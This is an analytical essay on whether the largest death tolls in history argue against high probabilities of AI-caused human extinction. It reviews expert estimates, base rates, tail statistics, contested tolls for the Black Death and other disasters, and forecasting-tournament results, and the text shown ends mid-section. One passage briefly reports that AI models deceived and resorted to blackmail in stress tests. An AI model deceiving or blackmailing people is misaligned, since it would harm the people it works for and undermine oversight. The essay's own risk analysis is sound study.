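# The largest death tolls in history as an argument against high AI extinction probabilities

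## What the argument says

For several years, AI researchers and executives have publicly estimated the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and many of their estimates are ten percent or higher. Some forecasters and critics reply that, given past death tolls, a one-in-ten chance of a single technology killing everybody is implausible. Historians know of no war, plague or famine that killed more than roughly a tenth to a fifth of the people then alive, and most disasters remembered as enormous killed a far smaller share. Like insurers, these critics and forecasters start from how often something has happened before. However, their argument about extinction takes several forms that would prove different things, and the estimates it opposes do not all concern the same outcome.

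### The outcome and the estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute set two thresholds for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and experienced forecasters debated global dangers. As the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes them on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, a catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction reduces the world population to below 5,000. With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, and extinction leaves fewer than one survivor per 1.6 million people. Alexander is unsure whether anything in recorded history reached even the threshold for a catastrophe, because the deaths in the worst candidates were spread over decades.

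Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both extinction and any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. An unrecoverable collapse therefore counts even if people live through it, and some authors include a permanent loss of human control over AI. This difference matters greatly for an argument from death tolls, because a future in which machines rule and nobody dies has a death toll of zero, and past plagues are not evidence of how likely it is.

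Here a double-digit estimate means a stated probability of at least ten percent that AI will cause human extinction, usually by 2100. In September 2026, several people gave such estimates for a much shorter period. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, or research on whether AI systems will keep to human intentions, at the AI company Anthropic. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and he later said that the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. When the BBC put the number to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, he replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable, according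 to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

Two more estimates come from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published the same autumn. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least ten percent, which he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, so the interviews don't measure how common such views are. All four men were speaking only of extinction.

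The best-known survey figure covers more than extinction. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues, and it released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian summary, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis and a response rate of about a tenth. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. The question's English wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 round, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who gave 2 percent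 to extinction and 8 percent to disempowerment would have answered 10 percent without holding a double-digit estimate for extinction. The median doesn't show how many respondents were in that position.

Another 10 percent estimate can be mistaken for a probability of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which most of the species could survive. Lists of estimates by well-known people, such as the 10 to 25 percent given for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, are even harder to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes such a list and warns that "doom" in it may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent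 disempowerment. The argument from death tolls therefore applies in full to what Hubinger, Hinton, Nanda and Irving said, and to an unknown part of the survey median.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The maximum death fraction in recorded history is modest.
2. An AI disaster belongs with the disasters of the past, or at least nobody has shown that it differs from them.
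3. A probability should start from the base rate.
4. So a double-digit estimate needs evidence particular to AI, and nobody has supplied it.

The death fraction of an event is the number of deaths it caused divided by the world population when it began. An event that kills 80 million people out of 8 billion has a death fraction of 1 percent. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a range of 1 to 5 percent for the 1918 influenza. The maximum death fraction is the largest value in a given list of events. The two camps mostly agree on this premise. Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI as high as 33 percent, cites about 20 percent each for the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

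The dispute begins with whether AI is comparable to those events. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a future case is compared, and the choice of class can largely determine the answer. In a passage that Hanania reproduces, Alexander imagines an opponent who counts a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. He responds with a different class, the dozen or so times one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one. Those who argue from death tolls can claim that AI is like a war or a plague, or only that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims a difference. The second claim is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion, because a failure to show that two things differ is not a reason to think they are alike.

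The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity, a base rate of about 2 percent a year for disasters of that size. Taking the outside view means forecasting from such a rate before looking at the particulars of the case. Alexander gives the example of pandemics of natural origin. Past centuries suggest a risk of about 25 percent per century, or about 20 percent by 2100, but because medicine has improved, he considers the tournament experts' estimate of 8 percent a reasonable reading of the same data. He starts from the base rate, and the particulars then lower the estimate by more than half. The third premise does not require forecasters to stay any closer to the base rate than this.

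Recent critics have mostly objected that the forecasts lack evidence. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls Hubinger's number "a hunch with a percent sign" and cites the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI extinction forecasters have no special knowledge or models to draw on. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, demands claims that someone could in principle prove or disprove. Hinton concedes part of this when he says that nobody knows how to make the estimate.

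Those who assign a high probability to extinction can point to some experimental results. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulated settings, though such experiments do not show an immediate threat of extinction. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether results like these are evidence of extinction risk or only of misbehaviour.

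Shendruk's complaint also fits badly with the premise about base rates. She writes that AI-caused extinction has no baseline because it has never happened. If she is right, nobody can state a probability, so her point doesn't show that the probability is low. A critic who accepts this reasoning may disregard Hubinger's ten percent, but must also disregard a rival's one in a thousand.

### Three versions of the inference

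People who cite the great death tolls often run together three different inferences from them.

The ceiling version of the argument holds that nothing will kill everyone because nothing has come close to doing so. If this were sound, the probability of extinction from AI would be zero or nearly zero. An estimate of 1 percent would be as mistaken as one of 10 percent, and so would the fractions of a percent that superforecasters give. (Superforecasters are forecasters with high measured accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions.) But treating the largest death toll so far as a limit requires some reason why larger ones cannot occur.

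The usual reason for thinking humanity is hard to kill is that people live nearly everywhere. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, which he considers a very high bar even for several threats combined. Alexander makes a similar point about nuclear war, saying that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at first, and probably through any nuclear winter that followed. He adds that AI may be an exception because it could hunt survivors down. These reasons are sensible, but they depend on geography and the means of killing, so past death tolls add little to them. They would be about as strong if the worst plague in history had killed 2 percent of humanity or 40 percent.

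The base-rate version of the argument is that there have been many disasters, or many inventions, and none has caused human extinction. How low a probability this supports depends on the number of cases, which the phrase "a base rate of zero" leaves out. Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to estimate the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After *n* trials without the event, it puts the chance at the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), assuming that the trials are alike and that every underlying chance seemed equally credible beforehand. A hundred harmless inventions give 1/102, or about 1 percent. The eleven large disasters since 1500 give 1/13, or nearly 8 percent, which is close to the figure the argument is meant to exclude. If each of those eleven had carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have survived all of them about 31 times in 100. With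 a hundred inventions at the same risk, it would have survived fewer than 3 times in 100,000.

If the count is sound and the reference class is right, the count establishes where an estimate should start. It also quantifies the fourth premise. To move from 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) to 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9), someone needs evidence that is eleven times as probable if AI is going to kill everyone as if it is not. For someone who starts at one in a thousand, the factor is 111. These requirements are demanding but not absurd. People with double-digit estimates would say they have met them, and the count cannot show that they are wrong.

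It also ignores how far past disasters fell short of extinction. Nobody thinks the 1918 influenza had an 8 percent chance of wiping out humanity, because it killed far too small a share of the population. The curve version uses this information by fitting a curve to the sizes of past disasters and reading off how often to expect one that kills everyone. The result depends on how quickly the frequency of disasters falls as their size grows. A distribution has a heavy tail when events many times larger than the typical one are rare but not negligible. Human height has no such tail, since no adult is ten times as tall as another. Disasters seem to have one. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, events that kill 1 percent of the population occur about twice a century and events that kill 10 percent occur once in five centuries, so a tenfold increase in size brings only a tenfold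 drop in frequency.

The tail exponent α measures that drop. For events in the tail,

P(size ≥ *k*·*x*) = *k*^(−α) · P(size ≥ *x*),

so at α = 1 an event ten times larger is a tenth as likely, and at α = 2 a hundredth. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Carried one step further, from 10 percent of humanity to all of it, the frequencies just given imply 0.0002 extinctions a year at α = 1, or about 1.5 percent between now and 2100. If the exponent were 2 from the 10 percent mark onward, the result would be 0.15 percent. For wars alone, Vasco Grilo, in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, discusses a fitted curve that gives any single war 3 chances in 10,000 of killing 8 billion people. He thinks even this much too high, because real tails usually start to fall faster at some point.

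If sound, the curve version would prove that there is a small positive probability that a disaster of a familiar kind will kill everyone. This conclusion is narrower than that of the ceiling version and more exact than that of the count. All the figures above are well under ten percent. They apply to AI only if the second premise holds, since the data consist of wars, plagues and similar disasters. The curve version also conflicts with the ceiling version, because a curve with a heavy tail assigns some probability to events larger than any yet seen. Anyone who relies on it should expect a disaster to exceed the present maximum eventually, and so cannot also treat that maximum as a limit.

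## The largest shares of humanity killed by single events

The argument's first premise depends on numbers that are unreliable for the events that matter most. Nobody knows how many people died in the largest disasters before about 1800, and estimates of the world's population at the time differ by tens of millions.

Most figures in the table below are based on Jacob Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the analysis that supplied the previous section's rate of 2 percent a year. Steinhardt studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and took his death tolls from Wikipedia's lists. Where two versions of his list disagree, the table gives both figures. Some of the other figures come from specialists. The economic historians Alfani and Murphy, in *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World*, put the Plague of Justinian at as many as 25 to 50 million deaths.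 The higher toll for the Americas is the 56 million deaths up to 1600 that Alexander Koch and colleagues at University College London calculated in 2019. Estimates for the 1918 influenza range from 17 million deaths, from Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2018), to 100 million, which Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller (2002) allowed as an upper limit. The higher toll for the Mongol conquests is the 20 percent that Scott Alexander cites, converted back into deaths.

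The COVID-19 figures are excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They cover only 2020 and 2021, for which the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation 18.2 million.

| Event | Deaths (millions) | World population at the start | Death fraction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, 541–549 | up to 25–50 | 261 million | up to 10–19% | 8 years |
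| An Lushan rebellion, 755–763 | 13–36 | 282 million | 5–13% | 8 years |
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1405 | 41–89 | 445 million | 9–20% | about 200 years |
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 43–122 | 450 million | 10–27% | 7 years |
| Population loss in the Americas after 1492 | 26–56 | 498 million | 5–11% | 100–200 years |
| Taiping war, from 1850 | 28–60 | 1.28 billion | 2.2–4.7% | 14–23 years |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 18–20 | 1.82 billion | 1.0–1.1% | 4 years |
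| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 | 1.86 billion | 0.9–5.4% | 2 years |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70–91 | 2.27 billion | 3.1–4.0% | 6 years |
| Chinese famine, 1959–1961 | 15–55 | 2.97 billion | 0.5–1.9% | 3 years |
| AIDS, 1981–2023 | 36–51 | 4.52 billion | 0.8–1.1% | 42 years, continuing |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | 15–18 | 7.8 billion | 0.2% | 2 years |

Every event whose higher estimate reaches 10 percent of humanity began before 1500, partly because fewer people were alive then. The 70 million deaths of the Second World War would have been about 16 percent of the people alive in 1346. This dating also means that the maximum death fraction comes from the period with the weakest evidence, and the evidence is weak for the Black Death, the usual candidate for the maximum.

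### The Black Death

The plague reached the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347, on ships from the Crimea, and crossed Europe in about five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) gives provisional death rates by country. About half the population died in Italy, France and Spain, and 55 percent in England, Scotland and Scandinavia. The rates were between 20 and 33 percent in Germany, Poland, the Low Countries and present-day Austria, Czechia and Hungary. Jedwab and his colleagues had no figures for Portugal and Switzerland, so they assumed 40 percent. The average for western Europe is 38.75 percent, or about 28 million deaths in a population of 72.8 million.

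Death rates varied widely around the average, even between nearby places. Trento lost 80 percent of its people and nearby Verona 45 percent. Florence and Venice lost about 60 percent, while Milan lost relatively few.

Other scholars, of whom the Norwegian historian Ole Benedictow is the best known, believe that the average was much higher. In *The Black Death*, Benedictow calculated that 50 million people died, or 60 percent of Europe's population. He used about 190 local studies that estimated mortality from documents such as tax lists or manorial records. In *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), he used about 300 studies and concluded that 60 percent had been a cautious figure. He concedes that only England has enough evidence for an approximate national rate, and that this rate applies to the English countryside. Asimov Press reports the historian John Aberth's estimate of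 51 to 58 percent, and points out that most of the data come from parts of Italy, England, Spain, France and Germany that were more urban than the rest of the continent.

Another weakness of the documents is that most record a fall in the number of taxpayers, tenants or priests without showing whether the missing people died or fled. According to OER Project's *Counting the Dead*, the diocese of Coventry and Lichfield was the only one in England to record the date of each priest's death. Half of its priests died, most of them within eight months, so the plague is the obvious cause, at least in that diocese.

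Pollen provides a check that does not depend on documents. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, collected 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. Medieval farming needed many workers, so they reasoned that if half the villagers in a region had died, its fields would have shrunk and its sediments would hold less cereal pollen and more pollen from the shrubs and trees that take over abandoned land. They compared the century before the plague with the century after it in 21 regions. They first tested the method in Sweden and Poland, where church tax payments give an independent indication of population. Both the pollen and the tax payments showed decline in Sweden and growth in Poland.

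Farming contracted sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but it held steady or expanded in much of central and eastern Europe, in Ireland and in parts of Spain and Portugal. Izdebski and colleagues conclude that historians were wrong to assume that poorly documented regions had suffered as much as well-documented ones.

This is strong evidence against a uniform death rate of 50 or 60 percent. It does not give a new total, because nobody can yet convert pollen into numbers of people, and because central and northern England and the Low Countries had too few sites to be included. The samples are also 58 years apart on average, so later outbreaks may have caused some of the decline, in which case the first outbreak killed fewer people than the pollen suggests.

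The pollen evidence lowers the smaller estimate less, because that estimate already uses fairly low death rates for central Europe. The two conflict most clearly over Spain. If, for illustration, Spain, Poland and the lands of present-day Austria, Czechia and Hungary each lost only 10 percent of their people, the western European toll would fall from 28 million to about 25 million. Benedictow's total would fall much further, since it depends on high mortality nearly everywhere. Researchers also disagree about the countryside, where at least three quarters of Europeans lived. Jedwab and colleagues call it a misconception that the Black Death hit towns harder than villages, because black rats were common in both. Izdebski's group thinks that crowding and bad sanitation may well have made towns deadlier. If so, death rates from town records are too high for most of the population.

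There is much less evidence outside Europe. Jedwab and colleagues consider it impossible to estimate mortality for eastern Europe, the Middle East or Asia, although they accept that it was high in Constantinople and Egypt. Islamic Law Blog's *Economic Impact and Consequences of the Plagues on the Medieval Middle East* (2020) puts Egypt's loss at a quarter to a third of its population. According to Gavi's *Book Review*, the historian James Belich argues that eastern Europe and the Islamic world suffered about as badly as western Europe, where he thinks half the population died in the first outbreak. Alfani and Murphy list China as possibly affected, perhaps from as early as 1331, and give the number of deaths beyond Europe and its surroundings as unknown. Historians still dispute whether the plague reached China and India in these years.

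The world share therefore depends heavily on assumptions about places with no figures. The next table starts with western Europe and adds regions one at a time. It assumes that Russia, the rest of eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa together had 50 million people and that China had 70 million. These round numbers are in line with common reconstructions and are used only for the arithmetic.

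| Assumption | Deaths | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe loses 39%, and nobody dies elsewhere | 28 million | 6% |
| Western Europe loses 39%, and its neighbours to the east and south lose 30% | 43 million | 10% |
| Western Europe loses 60%, and its neighbours lose half | 69 million | 15% |
| Western Europe loses 60%, its neighbours lose half, and China loses a third | 92 million | 20% |
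| Steinhardt's toll | 122 million | 27% |

The first row is certainly too low, since the plague also killed people in Constantinople and Egypt. The second is probably the most cautious total that accounts for the known deaths outside western Europe. Alexander's 20 percent requires both the highest European estimates and a severe epidemic in China, for which the evidence is poor.

Steinhardt's 27 percent requires even more deaths, some 53 million beyond those in the third row. That would be three quarters of all Chinese, or nearly a third of China and India together if India had 100 million inhabitants. His toll of 122 million equals the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of 75 million and 200 million, the ends of a range often quoted in popular accounts, and does not seem to be any historian's estimate. His 39 million for the Plague of Justinian likewise matches the geometric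 mean of 15 million and 100 million. Such a midpoint is a sensible summary when nothing better is available, but it is only as good as the two ends of the range, and a toll of 200 million would mean that 44 percent of humanity died.

Wikipedia's article *Black Death* gives a fall in world population from about 475 million to between 350 and 375 million during the fourteenth century, a loss of 21 to 26 percent. This net change also reflects famines, wars, several later outbreaks of plague and fewer births, so it overstates the share of people killed by one epidemic in seven years by an unknown amount.

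### Lost registers and a disputed plague

The An Lushan rebellion was a civil war in Tang China that lasted from 755 to 763. The higher estimate of its death toll comes from government registers, which listed about 52.9 million people in 755 and about 16.9 million in 764. Writers who count the whole difference as deaths arrive at 36 million, or 13 percent of humanity, which would make the rebellion one of the worst disasters in history.

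This figure is more simply explained by the state losing track of people than by two in three people in China dying within nine years. Tang officials kept the registers to collect taxes and labour, and the war destroyed their control over large parts of the country. Several north-eastern provinces ended the war under military governors who sent little revenue or information to the capital. Millions of people had moved south, and households that had dropped off the tax list had good reason to stay off it. The English records have the same weakness on a much smaller scale, since people could also disappear from those lists without dying.

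For the rebellion, Steinhardt uses 13 million deaths, or 4.6 percent of humanity, which is still a larger share than either world war killed on the figures in the table. But nobody can check that toll against the registers either, because they do not distinguish the dead from the missing. The same caution applies to the wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China, for which he gives 10 percent over 60 years in his working notes, with a question mark.

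The high estimates for the Plague of Justinian come largely from vivid eyewitness accounts from Constantinople and from comparison with the Black Death, which the same bacterium caused. Alfani and Murphy give a death rate of 25 to 50 percent for the affected regions, and about 50 percent for Egypt and other crowded areas. Applying such rates to the population of the Mediterranean world gives tens of millions of deaths.

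Lee Mordechai, Merle Eisenberg and colleagues challenged this picture in *The Justinianic Plague* (2019). They argued that if a third or a half of the population had died within a few years, papyri, inscriptions, coins, burials and pollen should show a break in the 540s, and they found no clear one. New laws and inscriptions continued to appear, and farmers continued to work the land. Other historians have replied that governments can keep functioning through very high mortality, as several did in the fourteenth century, and that much of this evidence is too sparse or too poorly dated to rule out a disaster.

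The critics argue against tolls in the tens of millions without proposing a precise alternative, so the table has no firm lower figure for this plague. Their case has become stronger since the Black Death's death rates turned out to vary so much by region. If historians cannot safely apply death rates from Tuscany to Bohemia in the same decade, they have even less reason to apply fourteenth-century rates to sixth-century Syria. A death fraction of 15 percent for the Plague of Justinian is possible, but it should not count as a second, independent confirmation that disasters of that size happen.

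### Boundaries, duration and divisor

Even if historians agreed on every death, they could still disagree about the largest share of humanity killed by a single event, because they might define "single event" differently.

Egypt lost a quarter to a third of its people in the first outbreak of the Black Death, but perhaps more than 40 percent by the end of the fifteenth century, after repeated outbreaks. The Taiping war killed about 28 million people between 1850 and 1864. Including the drought and famine up to 1873 raises the toll to 60 million and more than doubles the death fraction. The dates for the Mongol conquests run from 1206, when Genghis Khan united the Mongols, to 1405, when Timur died. Timur came to power long after the Mongol empire had broken up, and a historian could easily treat his campaigns as a separate series of wars. Jedwab and colleagues mention that Mongol conquest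 and the trade that followed may have brought plague back into contact with human populations. If the conquests and plague were counted as one disaster for that reason, the death fraction would be 20 percent or more, even with moderate tolls.

The losses in the Americas raise the opposite question of whether to split a single entry. One version of Steinhardt's list counts European colonisation as one event that killed 26 million people over two centuries. Another version separately lists a smallpox epidemic in Mexico around 1520 (6 million deaths) and an epidemic of a disease called cocoliztli in the 1540s (9 million). The population collapse killed at least 5 percent of humanity if it is counted as one event, but none of the separate epidemics reaches 2 percent. The share of humanity killed also does not show that nearly everyone died in some places, which matters for a different part of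 the argument.

Two events that kill similar shares of humanity can be very different shocks if one lasts much longer than the other. Over two centuries, everyone alive at the start would have died anyway, and so would several generations after them. If about 3.5 percent of a medieval population died in an ordinary year, some 3 billion people died of all causes between 1206 and 1405, and the 41 million victims of the Mongol conquests were a little over 1 percent of them. At the same rate, about 110 million people would have died anyway in the seven years of the Black Death. The plague added 43 million deaths on the cautious total or 69 million on the higher one, an increase of about 40 to 60 percent. Short events are therefore more relevant to a comparison with sudden extinction.

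A time limit deals with this problem. The tournament's limit is five years, so Alexander doubts on Astral Codex Ten that the Mongol conquests or the Black Death qualify as catastrophes.

The Mongol conquests do not qualify. Steinhardt's working notes put most of them within 133 years, so a toll of 9.2 percent, spread evenly, comes to about 0.3 percent of humanity in any five years. The killing was not spread evenly, and Steinhardt guesses that the worst five years killed 1.5 to 2 percent. Doubling that to match Alexander's total of 20 percent gives 3 or 4 percent, which is still far below the threshold. The Mongols would qualify only if half of all their victims over two centuries had died within a single five-year period.

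Whether the Black Death killed 10 percent of humanity within five years depends mainly on its total death toll, since the first outbreak passed through Europe between 1347 and 1352 and only the later recurrences stretch over decades. Ten percent of 450 million is 45 million. The cautious total of 43 million falls just short even if every death occurred within five years. With 69 million deaths, the plague qualifies even if the deaths were spread evenly over the seven years from 1346 to 1353, because about 11 percent of humanity would still have died within five years. Deaths in China would count only if they happened in the same five years, which an outbreak beginning in 1331 makes less likely. Alexander's doubt is therefore reasonable because of the size of the toll, though Steinhardt's figure of 122 million would remove it.

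Whether the Plague of Justinian qualifies also depends on which toll is used. If the deaths were spread evenly over eight years, the tolls in the table imply that between 6 and 12 percent of humanity died within five years. The An Lushan rebellion killed about 8 percent even if everyone missing from the registers had died. The Second World War killed a little over 3 percent. Recorded history thus contains at most two catastrophes by the tournament's definition, and possibly none.

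Dividing deaths by a regional population instead of the world's does the most to make past disasters look larger. The figures most people remember, such as a third or a half for the Black Death, are shares of Europe's population. The Second World War killed about 10 percent of Europe's population, according to OER Project, but 3 to 4 percent of the world's. The figure used for world population can also vary. For a toll of 43 million, using 475 million people instead of 450 million lowers the share only from 9.6 to 9.1 percent. The choice matters more for AIDS because the world's population has grown so much during the epidemic. The 42 million AIDS deaths up to 2023 equal 0.9 percent of the people alive in 1981, but only about 0.5 percent of those alive in 2023.

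Depending on these choices, the maximum death fraction ranges from about 7 percent (the cautious Black Death toll, spread evenly over seven years, with only five counted) to 27 percent (Steinhardt's toll without the five-year limit). The usual summary of a tenth to a fifth fairly describes the middle of this range. The fourfold difference matters to historians and to anyone who fits a curve to the data, but it matters less to the premise that no recorded event came near to killing everyone. Even the popular figure of 200 million deaths would have left more than half of humanity alive.

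### How often large disasters have happened

The maximum is a single observation, so it can't show how often disasters of a given size occur. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the published version of Steinhardt's draft, is the count of disasters that both sides of the argument can use most easily. He wrote a program that collected Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, and calculated a death fraction for each event. He left out genocides because most took place during wars and their victims were already in the war totals. He also looked at technological disasters, but their tolls were far smaller.

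His list has 85 events that each killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He says the Taiping rebellion appears twice, as a war and as a famine. He then made a shorter list of the 17 events that lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1 percent. He describes these in the text as 5 wars, 8 famines and 4 epidemics, but the list in the draft has 4 wars and 5 epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, which is how he gets a rate of 2 percent a year.

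The count of eleven is uncertain because many of the events are close to the 1 percent threshold. Eight of them have death fractions between 1.1 and 1.4 percent, and if those eight tolls were all a quarter too high, five of the events would drop off the list. The First World War is included because Steinhardt used a toll of 20 million. An earlier version of his list used 18 million, which is just under 1 percent. The 1918 influenza would drop out on the lowest modern estimate. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 narrowly misses the list at 29 million deaths, but many historians would put its toll high enough to include it. The Taiping war killed more than 2 percent of humanity but lasted too long to qualify. It is safe to infer a rate of one or two such disasters a century, but not a more precise figure.

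*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives a rate of 0.2 percent a year for events that kill 10 percent of humanity, which implies a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years. No fast event since 1500 has killed close to that share, so he bases the rate on a pattern he finds among all the events above 1 percent, in which frequency drops tenfold for each tenfold increase in size. A direct count gives a lower rate of about 0.09 percent a year, because the list contains two fast events above 10 percent, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, in the roughly 2,250 years since its earliest entry, Qin's wars of unification in China. The rate would be lower still if the Plague of Justinian was smaller than he assumes. The two rates are compatible. At 0.2 percent a year, one would expect about one such disaster since 1500, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none.

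Steinhardt thinks the older part of the list is incomplete. The number of listed events per century jumps around 1500 and again around 1900 for every type of disaster, including famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The list has 6 fast events in the 1,730 years before 1500 and 11 in the five centuries since, a sixfold rise in the apparent rate. A real change of that size is hard to believe, and the spread of archives, censuses and newspapers is a much more natural explanation. He therefore calculates his main rate from 1500 onwards. He found no reason in two statistical tests to reject a constant rate between 1500 and 1900, and he suspects that the cluster of disasters between 1850 and 1950 is also an effect of better reporting.

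The gap is easy to see in India. Five of the eleven fast disasters since 1500 were famines wholly or partly in India, but none of the six before 1500 was specifically Indian, although perhaps a quarter of humanity lived there. Indian harvests also failed before 1630, but few records from that time that could support a death toll have survived. Our World in Data (2023) describes the same effect for epidemics, noting that without good records, people failed to recognise the impact of many outbreaks or forgot them, so people today tend to underestimate how frequent and severe they were.

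The list also has fewer small events than expected. If the pattern above 1 percent continued downwards, a disaster that kills 0.1 percent of humanity would occur about once every five years, but the observed frequency is 0.08 a year, or slightly less than once a decade. Steinhardt suggests that less severe events may be under-reported. The other possible explanation is that the pattern changes below 1 percent, and the list alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

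Missing events make disasters look rarer than they were, while inflated tolls make the famous ones look larger. Critics of high extinction estimates who rely on the *frequency* of past disasters are therefore probably using too low a figure for the years before 1500. The *maximum* is more reliable, because a forgotten Indian famine would have had to kill about 40 percent of the people in India to exceed even the cautious estimate of the Black Death's toll. A famine that large could be missing from the surviving documents of a poorly recorded century, but the Indian famines that historians know about killed between 1 and 2 percent of humanity.

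The recent past differs from both of these periods. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. He attributes the decline in famine to better food production and storage, and hopes the decline will last. He attributes the decline in war to American dominance after 1945, though he is less sure of that. Epidemics have hardly declined, with two in the first half of the century, one in the second, and COVID-19 since. A rate averaged over five centuries may therefore be too high for famine today and about right for disease.

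## The forecasters' case that killing everyone has no precedent

In two projects in 2022 and 2023, superforecasters explained why they thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction by 2100. They wrote less about past disasters than one might expect from people who usually start from base rates, and more about how hard it would be to reach every person.

### The 2022 tournament

Over four stages from June to October 2022, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the chances of various disasters, wrote rationales, and revised both in teams. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Her table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two counts are probably swapped.

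The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. For questions about years after 2030, they asked participants to predict the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Hadshar reports some evidence that this is true for short-range questions, but considers it unclear whether it is true for long-range ones. The organisers also gave prizes for good rationales.

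About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The table gives the median forecasts of these AI experts and of the superforecasters.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

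The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but still well below ten percent. Anyone with a double-digit estimate disagrees with the typical member of both groups. The medians were lower among the participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, at 0.088 percent for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent for the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters outscored the experts by predicting one another's forecasts, which they may have done only because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts.

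The superforecasters' low figures already include a large allowance for AI being unlike past disasters. In a survey after the tournament, their median for extinction by a natural pathogen by 2100 was 0.0018 percent. Their figure for AI is about 200 times higher, although some of the largest known death tolls, as a share of population, came from disease and none came from AI. They differed from the experts over how much larger the allowance should be.

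It is harder to tell what they would have said if they had been sure that AI would become very powerful. The same survey asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent and the AI experts' was 6 percent. Without the assumption, their medians for extinction by AI were 0.225 percent and 2 percent. Hadshar describes the superforecasters' change as a more than fourfold increase in AI risk, but the question she quotes is about human extinction and does not name a cause. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give the same 1 percent and 6 percent as the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause, so some or all of the increase may come from the change of question.

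### Reasons from history and reasons from difficulty

Each team summarised its members' arguments, a few of which were about the past. One team wrote that the death of nearly everyone was very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Another cited people's "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions". Neither team could have been so confident if the Black Death had killed nine in ten people worldwide.

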